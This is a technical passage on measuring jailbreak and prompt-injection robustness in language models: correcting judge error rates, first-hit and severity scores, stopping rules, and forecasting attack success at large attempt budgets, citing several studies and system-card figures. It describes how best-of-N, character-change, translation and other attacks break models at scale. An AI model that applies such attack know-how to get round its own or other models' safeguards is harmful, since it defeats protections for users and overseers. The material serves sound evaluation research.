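If p is the true rate of harmful completions, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the judge will flag a share pd + (1 − p)f of all completions. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{d - f}$$

If a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, an observed harmful rate of 1.5% is corrected to (1.5 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.56%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

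An imperfect judge overstates rates below f/(f + 1 − d), where its false positives and misses cancel, and understates rates above it. That point is 9.1% in this example. Judge errors therefore make robust models look worse and weak models look better, so the models seem more alike.

The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of d and f, which testers get by having people label a sample of completions. When harmful completions are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of f. Suppose the observed 1.5% comes from 10,000 attempts, and testers estimated f from 200 harmless completions and d from 50 harmful ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points for the corrected rate, which is larger than the 0.56% estimate. Labelling 10,000 harmless completions instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.18 points.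 Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels unequally between harmless and harmful completions.

With too few labels, the formula can produce impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended items were really in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's false-positive rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A poor judge also makes the estimate less precise, because the formula divides by d − f, which is smaller for a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of this difference, so halving the difference doubles the standard error.

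### Checking the first hit by hand

First-hit scores have a practical advantage here because checking one hit takes little work. A person reads the first completion that the judge flags. If it's harmless, the search resumes until the person confirms a hit, and the position of that hit is the first-hit rank.

In the example with p = 0.1%, one flagged completion in 12 is genuine, so the person reads about 12 completions per request. Because the judge misses a tenth of the harmful completions, the first confirmed hit takes 1,111 attempts on average instead of 1,000, which is a small error compared with stopping after 92. Hughes and colleagues' best-of-N results have this kind of protection, since people reviewed the answers that GPT-4o had flagged.

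The saving disappears for requests that the model never complies with. If it resists all 10,000 attempts, the judge will still wrongly flag about 100 completions, and the person has to read them all. Resuming is also harder in an adaptive search. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that stopping on a judge's verdict can change which responses the search generates, so an attacker model should receive the person's verdict before it writes its next prompt.

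Someone who wants the full hit count can check a random sample of the hits. If 8% of the sampled hits are actually harmful, about 8% of all the hits probably are. This removes most of the error from false positives without an estimate of f, but it doesn't count the harmful completions the judge missed.

### What judges count as harmful

Both remedies depend on people being able to recognize a harmful completion. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness. Only five developed their own definition, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

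They then gave eight judges the same 1,040 completions, which came from one attack on two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of them as successful attacks. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's reported misses and false alarms.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
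|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 2.4% |
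| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% |

So a false-positive rate of 1% is close to what the better judges achieved. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 completions, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that humans labelled as successes. The judges' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

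The choice of judge could reverse the comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look significantly more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. Much of the HarmBench classifier's gap arose because it failed to count 14 Llama-3 answers to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 answers, nearly all of them refusals, mostly to requests about weapons.

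Errors like these recur on the same requests. A judge that flags refusals mentioning bombs as harmful will record a false hit almost immediately on every bomb-related request and perhaps none on other requests. At the same average false-positive rate, these concentrated errors inflate ASR@N less than evenly spread errors would, but they make a few requests look very easy to break.

The correction formula can also widen a false gap between models. The HarmBench classifier flagged 23 Llama-2 completions and 10 Llama-3 completions. Correcting both counts with the classifier's overall error rates gives success rates of 6.9% and 2.4%, which widens the gap from 2.5 percentage points to 4.5. By the human labels, Llama-2 had slightly fewer successes than Llama-3, 22 against 26. The classifier caught 17 of the 22 but only 10 of the 26, so one detection rate doesn't fit both models. Testers who compare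 models need to measure the judge's errors on each one.

These detection rates are rough because they come from only 48 successes. The best-performing judge detected 39 of the 48, which is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 90%. The rates also depend on one annotator's standard, and Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found a much larger disagreement for an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a model applying the StrongREJECT rubric. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for the classifier only translated the request back into English. The rubric was more lenient than the classifier for an attack that uses fictional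 stories, giving a success rate of 37.3% compared with the classifier's zero.

Some of these differences are mistakes and some are differences of definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* illustrates the distinction with a deliberately silly definition, under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but its labels wouldn't measure safety. The correction formula can make a judge's results match the human labels, but it can't show that the humans chose a sensible standard.

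### Mild and serious hits

A yes-or-no label also treats a vague answer and a complete one the same. Suppose the second completion in a list gives some relevant information with heavy caveats, and the seventh answers the request in full. The first-hit rank is 2, and a search that stops there never reaches the full answer.

Testers can grade the severity of each completion and calculate a first-hit rank for each level. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale from 1 to 5, on which 1 is an explicit refusal, 3 is partial compliance and 5 is full compliance without meaningful reservations. If the example's two hits, at ranks 2 and 7, are graded 3 and 5, the first-hit rank is 2 at a threshold of 3 and 7 at a threshold of 5, giving reciprocal ranks of 0.5 and 0.14. Raising the threshold can delay or remove the first hit but never bring it forward, so the reciprocal rank never rises.

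The threshold can change results a great deal. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, a stricter severity threshold cut the number of broken behaviours on one model from 67 to 24. The judge's error rates need measuring separately at each threshold, because serious hits are rarer and even a few false positives can outnumber the real ones.

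Severity scores can also be added up over the whole list. Discounted cumulative gain can do this with graded labels, though it gives later hits less credit. A plain severity total ignores order but depends on the value assigned to each grade. Suppose one model gives six mild answers in ten attempts and another gives a single severe answer. If a mild answer is worth 1/3 and a severe one is worth 1, the first model has the worse total, 2 to 1. If a mild answer is worth 1/10, the second model is worse, 1 to 0.6. Reporting a separate rank or count at each severity threshold avoids having to decide how many mild answers equal a severe one.

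Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, use weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Three judge models label each answer a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. With the study's settings, the score for one answer is

$$0.5\,s - 0.5\,h\,w\,(1 - 0.2\,c) - 0.1\,H$$

where s and h are the shares of judges who call it a safe alternative and a harmful disclosure, w is the average severity weight among those who call it harmful, c is the share who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer, and H measures disagreement among the judges on a scale from 0 to 1. A unanimous harmful label without a disclaimer scores −0.17 at low severity and −0.5 at high severity. The model's score is the average over all prompts, and lower is worse.

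This score can separate models with the same ordinary success rate. After five rounds of adaptive attack, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 both gave harmful disclosures for 98.9% of the prompts, but they scored −0.341 and −0.304. Besides severity, the difference could come from disclaimers or from how often the judges agreed.

Dimino and colleagues conclude that longer attacks produce more disclosures and more serious ones. Their totals don't establish the increase in seriousness, because the score also falls when disclosures become more frequent but no more severe. For Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, the success rate rose by about a quarter between the second and fifth rounds, from 76.3% to 95.9%, while the score fell by about a fifth, from −0.223 to −0.266. The researchers also stopped each attack at its first harmful disclosure, so they couldn't observe whether a worse one would have followed.

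A severity scale should also specify whether it measures the model's compliance or the answer's usefulness. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could call an answer harmful even if its code wouldn't run, because they were judging whether the model had complied. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning answers that are false, incoherent or unrelated to the request. Its evaluation runs code in a sealed environment and compares technical claims with experts' reference answers. An answer that fails those checks gives an attacker little help, but it still shows that the model tried to comply. A developer studying refusals may want to count it, while someone estimating real-world damage may not.

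### Ten hits or one flaw

A hit count can also include repeats. Ten harmful completions could be ten versions of the same answer, all reached through the same gap in the model's training. Software testers call a wrong output a failure and the defect behind it a fault. A hit count measures failures, but a developer planning repairs would rather know the number of faults.

If all ten hits in list B have the same cause and each of the nine hits in list C has a different one, C needs more repair work even though B has more hits. The grouping doesn't change an ordinary user's risk, which is still higher with B. Shared causes also support first-hit scores, because if every later hit repeats the first, a developer who stops at the first hit and fixes its cause has missed very little. But the developer has to continue the search to find out whether the later hits are repeats.

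To count distinct failures, the tester needs a rule for grouping hits. Grouping by near-identical wording may produce many groups, while grouping by type of harm may put all hits about fraud into one. A rule closer to the developer's needs would group hits that the same repair prevents, but the tester can't apply it fully until someone has made the repair and rerun the attempts.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose a method that automatically sorts test prompts into 32 clusters, using patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with harmful requests. They hold that rewording a prompt shouldn't count as testing something new. In tests on three models, the share of clusters covered rose by only 0.35% on average when they added reworded prompts to a test set, compared with 5.97% for the same number of new prompts. An older measure, which counts distinct patterns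 among the most active neurons, rose nearly as much with reworded prompts (16.9%) as with new ones (23.3%).

The number of groups is still partly the tester's choice. Wei and colleagues used 32 clusters, while the two prompt collections in their study have 44 and 10 categories of harm. A count of distinct failures can't exceed the number of groups, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the groups were defined. Their method also groups prompts rather than completions, although one prompt can lead to different kinds of harmful answer.

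### How soon each failure appears

Once the hits are in groups, the tester can ask how early the search found each kind. Software testers face a similar question when they choose the order in which to run a set of tests. Their usual score is the Average Percentage of Faults Detected, or APFD, which *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation* (2025) defines as

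$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TF_i is the position of the first test that detects fault i. In red-teaming, the tests are attempts and the faults are distinct failures.

Suppose ten attempts reveal three distinct failures. If they first appear at positions 1, 4 and 9, the positions sum to 14 and the APFD is 1 − 14/30 + 1/20, or 0.58. If they first appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, the APFD is 0.85. The reciprocal rank is 1 in both cases.

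APFD averages a separate credit for each failure. A failure first seen at position r earns (n − r + ½)/n, so with n = 10, positions 1, 4 and 9 earn 0.95, 0.65 and 0.15. The credit falls in equal steps, as it does in Talokar and colleagues' score for the first jailbreak, so APFD doesn't weight the first few attempts as heavily as reciprocal rank does.

*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) measures both how soon a series of tests finds its first fault and how many faults it finds over time. On a LLaMA model, a fault-based ordering of the tests needed 14.3% fewer tests to reach the first fault than an ordering based on varied sentences. But it reports that the varied ordering was equally effective over time. A first-fault score alone would have made the fault-based ordering look clearly better.

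APFD measures how quickly a search finds failures, not how many it finds. A model with one failure, found on the first attempt, gets 0.95, while a model with three, found on attempts 1, 4 and 9, gets 0.58. Treating a high score as a sign of a weak model would wrongly rank the first model as weaker. The score is safer for comparing two search methods on the same model. The tester can pool the distinct failures found by either method, use that total as m, and give a method no credit for failures it missed.

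Researchers who adapt APFD to AI systems sometimes skip the grouping step. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a study of image and other classifiers, treats every misclassified input as a separate fault. Under that rule, list B has ten faults at positions 1 to 10 and an APFD of 0.50. If all ten hits count as one fault, its APFD is 0.95. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) renames the score the average percentage of *failure* detection to make the change explicit.

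### The chance that the next hit is new

A tester who has grouped the hits can also estimate whether more searching would find new kinds of failure. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next hit will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of hits. If 12 hits include three kinds that have each appeared once, the estimate is 3/12, or 25%. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

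To see why it works, suppose each of the 12 hits in turn had come last. That hit would have been of a new kind only if no other hit was of the same kind. This is true of three of the 12, so a quarter of the possible last hits would have been of a new kind.

The estimate is per hit, and most attempts may not produce a hit. If the 12 hits came from 600 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind of failure is about 3/600, or 0.5%. *STADS* (2018) applies the same reasoning to fuzzing, which looks for bugs in software by automatically feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. It treats the behaviours that the inputs reveal like species in an ecological survey, where many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen.

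This estimate also depends on how the tester groups the hits. It is 100% if the tester treats every hit as its own kind, making all 12 singletons, and zero if all 12 go in one group. With so few hits, one more singleton among the 12 would raise the estimate from 25% to 33%. False hits can also distort it, because an odd completion that the judge flagged by mistake may look like a rare new kind of failure, so the tester should check the singletons by hand first.

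The formula assumes that the next hit comes from the same search as the earlier ones. An adaptive attacker that finds a working prompt and keeps reusing it will produce many repeats and few singletons, so the estimate for that attacker will be low. Another attacker who starts with a different approach could still find something new on the first hit.

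## Stopping rules and estimates of the harm not yet sampled

Counting hits, grading them and grouping them all require completions generated after the first hit. A search that stops at its first hit never generates those completions, so no later analysis can recover the hit count. Testers still stop early because it takes fewer attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of a hit and the budget is 100 attempts, a search that stops at the first hit makes about 10 attempts on average instead of 100.

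How much they save depends on the request. These are the average numbers of attempts with a budget of 100, including a compromise that stops at the third hit:

| Chance of a hit per attempt | Stop at first hit | Stop at third hit | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 1% | 63 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Stopping early saves many attempts on requests that are easy to jailbreak and almost none on hard ones. A developer whose model fails once in a thousand attempts would need only about 5% more attempts to get complete lists.

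A search can also stop by mistake. In the best-of-N tests by Hughes and colleagues, human reviewers rejected some of the answers that had ended a search, but the researchers didn't resume those searches. The requests then counted as unbroken with much of their sampling budget unused, which made the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off. Stopping at the first success also doesn't show whether the same prompt would work again. Hughes and colleagues had to sample further to learn that successful prompts worked again about 20% of the time.

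### Stopping at a later hit

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked on a similar problem in counting blood cells. In a count of 1,000 cells, a common type might come out at 20%, give or take 1.3 percentage points, and a rare type at 1%, give or take 0.31. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) points out that the first figure is needlessly precise for many purposes, while the second can't be distinguished from 2%. The right sample size depends on the frequency, which the count is meant to estimate.

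Inverse binomial sampling solves this by fixing the number of hits in advance and letting the number of attempts vary. If the m-th hit comes at attempt n, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

which Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved to be unbiased. To see why, note that the last attempt is always a hit, and the other m − 1 hits are equally likely to fall anywhere in the n − 1 attempts before it. Given n, the chance that the very first attempt was a hit is therefore (m − 1)/(n − 1). Averaged over all possible searches, that chance must equal p.

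Suppose the first hit comes at attempt 4 and the third at attempt 41. The reciprocal of the first-hit rank estimates p at 25%, while Haldane's rule estimates it at 2/40, or 5%. The exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.6% to 71% if the search stopped at the first hit, and from 1.5% to 17% if it stopped at the third. Haldane's rule needs at least two hits. If the search stops at the first hit, the only unbiased estimate of p is 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, which is useless for one request.

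When hits are rare, stopping after m of them gives a standard error of roughly 1/√m of the estimate, whatever p is. Ten hits give an error of about a third, and a hundred give about 10%. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) works out how much confidence such a rule can guarantee without knowing p. Proportional error is the right kind to control here. Estimates of 1.9p and 0.1p are equally far from the truth, but the low one is wrong by a factor of ten, as *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) observes.

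The search would never end on a request that never breaks, so the tester also needs a limit on attempts. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) studies this version, which stops at the chosen number of hits or the maximum number of attempts, whichever comes first. If the tester reaches the limit of N attempts with only k hits, the estimate can be k/N. The argument about the first attempt still applies, so the combined rule remains unbiased.

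Someone who has only first-hit ranks can still estimate the logarithm of p. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) uses

$$\widehat{\ln p} = -\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{R-1}\right)$$

with 0 for a hit on the first attempt. The average of this quantity is exactly ln p. For one request, the standard error can be as large as a factor of 3.6. Averaged over 100 requests, it gives the typical p (the geometric mean) to within about 13%. But the method needs a first hit for every request, so it fails if some requests never break.

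All these estimates assume that p stays the same throughout the search. Suppose an adaptive attacker finds a working prompt at attempt 39 and reuses it successfully at attempts 40 and 41. Haldane's rule again gives 5%, which overstates the attacker's chance of success before the discovery and greatly understates it afterward.

### When a search finds nothing

If 200 attempts produce no hits, the reciprocal rank is 0, but p may not be. The largest p consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value for which 200 misses in a row have a 5% chance:

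$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 1.5\%$$

If a tester makes n attempts without a hit, the 95% upper limit on the hit probability p is approximately 3/n. For 200 attempts, that limit is 1.5%. If p were 1.5%, a second run of 200 attempts would find at least one hit about 95% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a hit.

Pooling requests gives a tighter limit, but only on the average. If 200 attempts at each of 100 requests all fail, the average p is at most about 0.015%. One request could still have a p of 1.5% if the others are close to zero. In Anthropic's test of its stronger browser safeguards, no attack succeeded in ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. If those attempts were independent, the limit is 0.23% for the average across scenarios and 26% for any single one.

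The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every harmful completion. If it detects only 90% of them, the limit after 200 attempts rises from 1.5% to 1.7%.

### Predicting success rates at larger budgets

Attackers may make more attempts than testers can run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes SABER, a method for predicting the attack success rate at a large number of attempts from a small number.

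The tester makes n attempts at every request, without stopping at the first hit, and records the hits and misses. SABER then assumes that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The numbers α and β control its shape. When α is small, many requests have a p close to zero. SABER picks the α and β that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. A request with no hits is therefore evidence of a low p, but not of a p of exactly zero.

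A request with per-attempt probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta curve gives the share of requests still unbroken, which for large N is close to a constant times N^(−α). The success rate is then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The version that usually predicted best replaces the constant with the measured rate at n attempts:

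$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α). For random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with a HarmBench classifier as the judge, α was 0.37, so the multiplier is 0.43. The fitted curve leaves about 23% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts, so about 10% should be left after 1,000, but the measured share was 7.4%.

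This also explains why character changes overtake the rival attack, ADV-LLM, by the fifteenth attempt. ADV-LLM has an α of only 0.16, so a tenfold increase in its budget leaves 69% of the unbroken requests still unbroken. It starts ahead because it breaks some requests very easily, but it makes slow progress on the rest. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and associates a small α with rapidly growing risk.)

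SABER's main test covered three attacks, two models and two judges, or 12 combinations, on 159 HarmBench requests. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. But the baseline is weak because it takes the observed share of hits as the exact value of p. It treats a request with no hits in 100 attempts as unbreakable and one with a single hit as almost certain to break within 1,000, so it predicts that almost no new requests will break after the hundredth attempt.

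Five of the 12 combinations also had success rates above 98% at 1,000 attempts, which left little room for error. In the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 percentage points and its largest was 6, which is still accurate enough for many purposes. SABER can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three of the combinations would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to break 95% of requests. They needed 484, 320 and 223.

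The Beta curve passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have more requests that almost always or almost never broke than the curve predicts. A Beta curve also implies that every request breaks eventually, which is wrong if a filter blocks some of them every time. The paper offers an extension that treats a fixed share of requests as unbreakable, so the success rate levels off below 100%. But a tester would have to estimate that share, which is hard because a request that never breaks usually looks the same after 100 attempts as one that breaks once in 10,000.

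### What the counts can't determine

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that this problem holds more generally. Suppose each request gets one attempt and half the attempts succeed. Perhaps half the requests always succeed and the others never do, or perhaps every request succeeds half the time. With two attempts per request, the share of requests that succeed at least once would be 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. Testing a million more requests once each would not distinguish the two cases.

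In general, n attempts per request determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The unbroken share after more than n attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers, so very different curves can produce the same counts. Testing more requests makes the known averages more precise but usually doesn't determine those of the higher powers.

Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty using mathematics and coding problems that Llama 3 models had attempted 10,000 times each, where a "hit" is a correct solution. They asked what a tester could conclude about 1,000 attempts per problem from only 16, even with an unlimited number of problems. For the 70-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, and the actual figure was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%.

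If a share u of requests is unbroken after n attempts, the share unbroken after a larger number of attempts k lies between u^(k/n) and u, whatever the shape of the curve. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, between 0.01% and 40% will be unbroken after 1,000. The lower figure applies if every request has the same chance p of being broken on each attempt, and the upper one if the remaining requests can never be broken. A real test estimates u from a limited number of requests, so its range is wider. SABER narrows the range to a single prediction by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution across requests.

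The assumption also affects how testers should divide their attempts among requests. In SABER's simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. That division is sensible if the Beta curve is right, but ten attempts per request would give the tester little evidence that the curve was wrong, in which case it would be safer to make more attempts on each of fewer requests.

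An error in the fitted curve that hardly affects ASR@N can be serious for a tester interested in the most resistant requests. On one set of 127 easier mathematics problems, the Beta forecast of the unsolved share was 0.001% instead of 0.2%, about 200 times too low, but the forecast success rate was wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. The model had solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20% of attempts, and a smooth curve can't represent a single outlier like that.

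The Beta fit can also use searches that stopped early. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies it when requests receive different numbers of attempts. Its procedure gives each new attempt to the request with the fewest hits so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Since this choice depends only on past results, the formula for the fit doesn't change. The same reasoning covers a search that stops at its first hit, which contributes one hit and R − 1 misses. A collection of first-hit ranks, including searches that found no hit, can therefore be used to forecast ASR@N, although it can't recover the hit count for any one request.

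Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from earlier replies, because p must stay fixed for each request.

### Power laws and their critics

An older way to forecast is to fit a line to the success rates themselves. Hughes and colleagues noticed that their results were close to a power law,

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

which is a straight line when both sides are plotted on logarithmic scales. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 (7,200 for attacks using images or audio). The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

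Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting such lines. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally precise, but success rates at different budgets come from the same attempts and vary in precision. Some data may not follow a power law, and other data may follow one only at large budgets, so a line fitted to smaller budgets can have the wrong slope. In their tests, fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

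*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law itself is wrong. Its model assumes that the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta curve does. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore breaks a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before. A power law has a fixed exponent, but in Biroli's measurements the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. If this pattern is general, it may explain why SABER underestimates the success rate more often than it overestimates it.

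Biroli tested the forecasts on two small Qwen models with 400 requests, fitting them on up to 100 varied prompts per request and predicting results for up to 10,000. The predicted share of requests still unbroken was typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta curve on the two models.

On the smaller model, though, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and differed only after the unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than one request in a set of 400. Most of these experiments attacked the model by adding noise to its internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. The main judge was also poor. In a blind check on the smaller model, people agreed with only 14% of its hits. Biroli repeated the forecasts with a stricter judge, whose hits people agreed with 79% of the time, and the new model kept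 its advantage.

The size of the test set limits every such forecast. Other researchers had reported that the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Biroli attributes this to the hardest request in the set. Once every other request has almost certainly broken, the unbroken share depends only on that request's (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. A larger test set would contain even harder requests and delay the change, so the end of the curve reflects the hardest request more than the model.

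### Sampling rare answers directly

The alternative to extrapolation is to measure very small values of p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first did this by brute force, sending 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models and drawing 10,000 answers to each. For comparison, they took one "greedy" answer, generated by always picking the most likely next word.

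| Model | Requests with a hit, one greedy answer | Requests with a hit, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors add up over 10,000 answers and could account for some of these hits. But the same judge found hits for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If it errs about as often on all five models, its errors account for at most about 18 points of any model's rate, and most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B reflects real hits.

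Brute force is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity to make refusals less likely. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and give each hit a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of answers:

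$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here M is the number of answers, h is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities of answer x under the original and unsafe models.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate of p is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.01%. If the tester had instead drawn 500 answers from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful ones would have been 95%.

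The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but it is precise only if the two models resemble each other. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never writes, most runs will miss it and produce an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will include one such answer with a very large weight. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the two models, or by letting the unsafe version write the first few words and the original write the rest.

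Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which brute force had found no hits, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models don't have. The researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

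Even an accurate p applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated p was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A limit of 1.5% after 200 failed attempts therefore applies only to the prompt, or mixture of prompts, that the tester used, and a small change in phrasing can raise p far above that limit.

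To allow for this, they estimate how likely a group of new requests is to include a very dangerous one. If 0.1% of the tested requests have a p above some threshold, then 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Forecasts made this way from 30% of the reworded requests were reliable for the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every request in the larger group had other versions of itself in the smaller one. People who ask about subjects missing from the test set could face quite different risks.

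## What robustness reports state now and what they could add

According to VentureBeat, prompt injection was for years a risk that nobody measured. VentureBeat's counterexample is the system card that Anthropic released in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which separates results by type of product, number of attempts and safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

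As in the Opus 4.5 results, some scenarios must be far more resistant than others. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of breaking on each attempt, ten attempts would have broken about 86% of them, a larger share than 200 attempts actually broke.

### What developers and evaluators publish

In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also compares its models with other developers' on a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with several partners. The chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For a single attempt, it was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. If the order of attempts is random, Sol's two rates imply an MRR over 15 attempts of between 0.06 and 0.08, so a reader who has success rates at two attempt budgets learns little more from the MRR.

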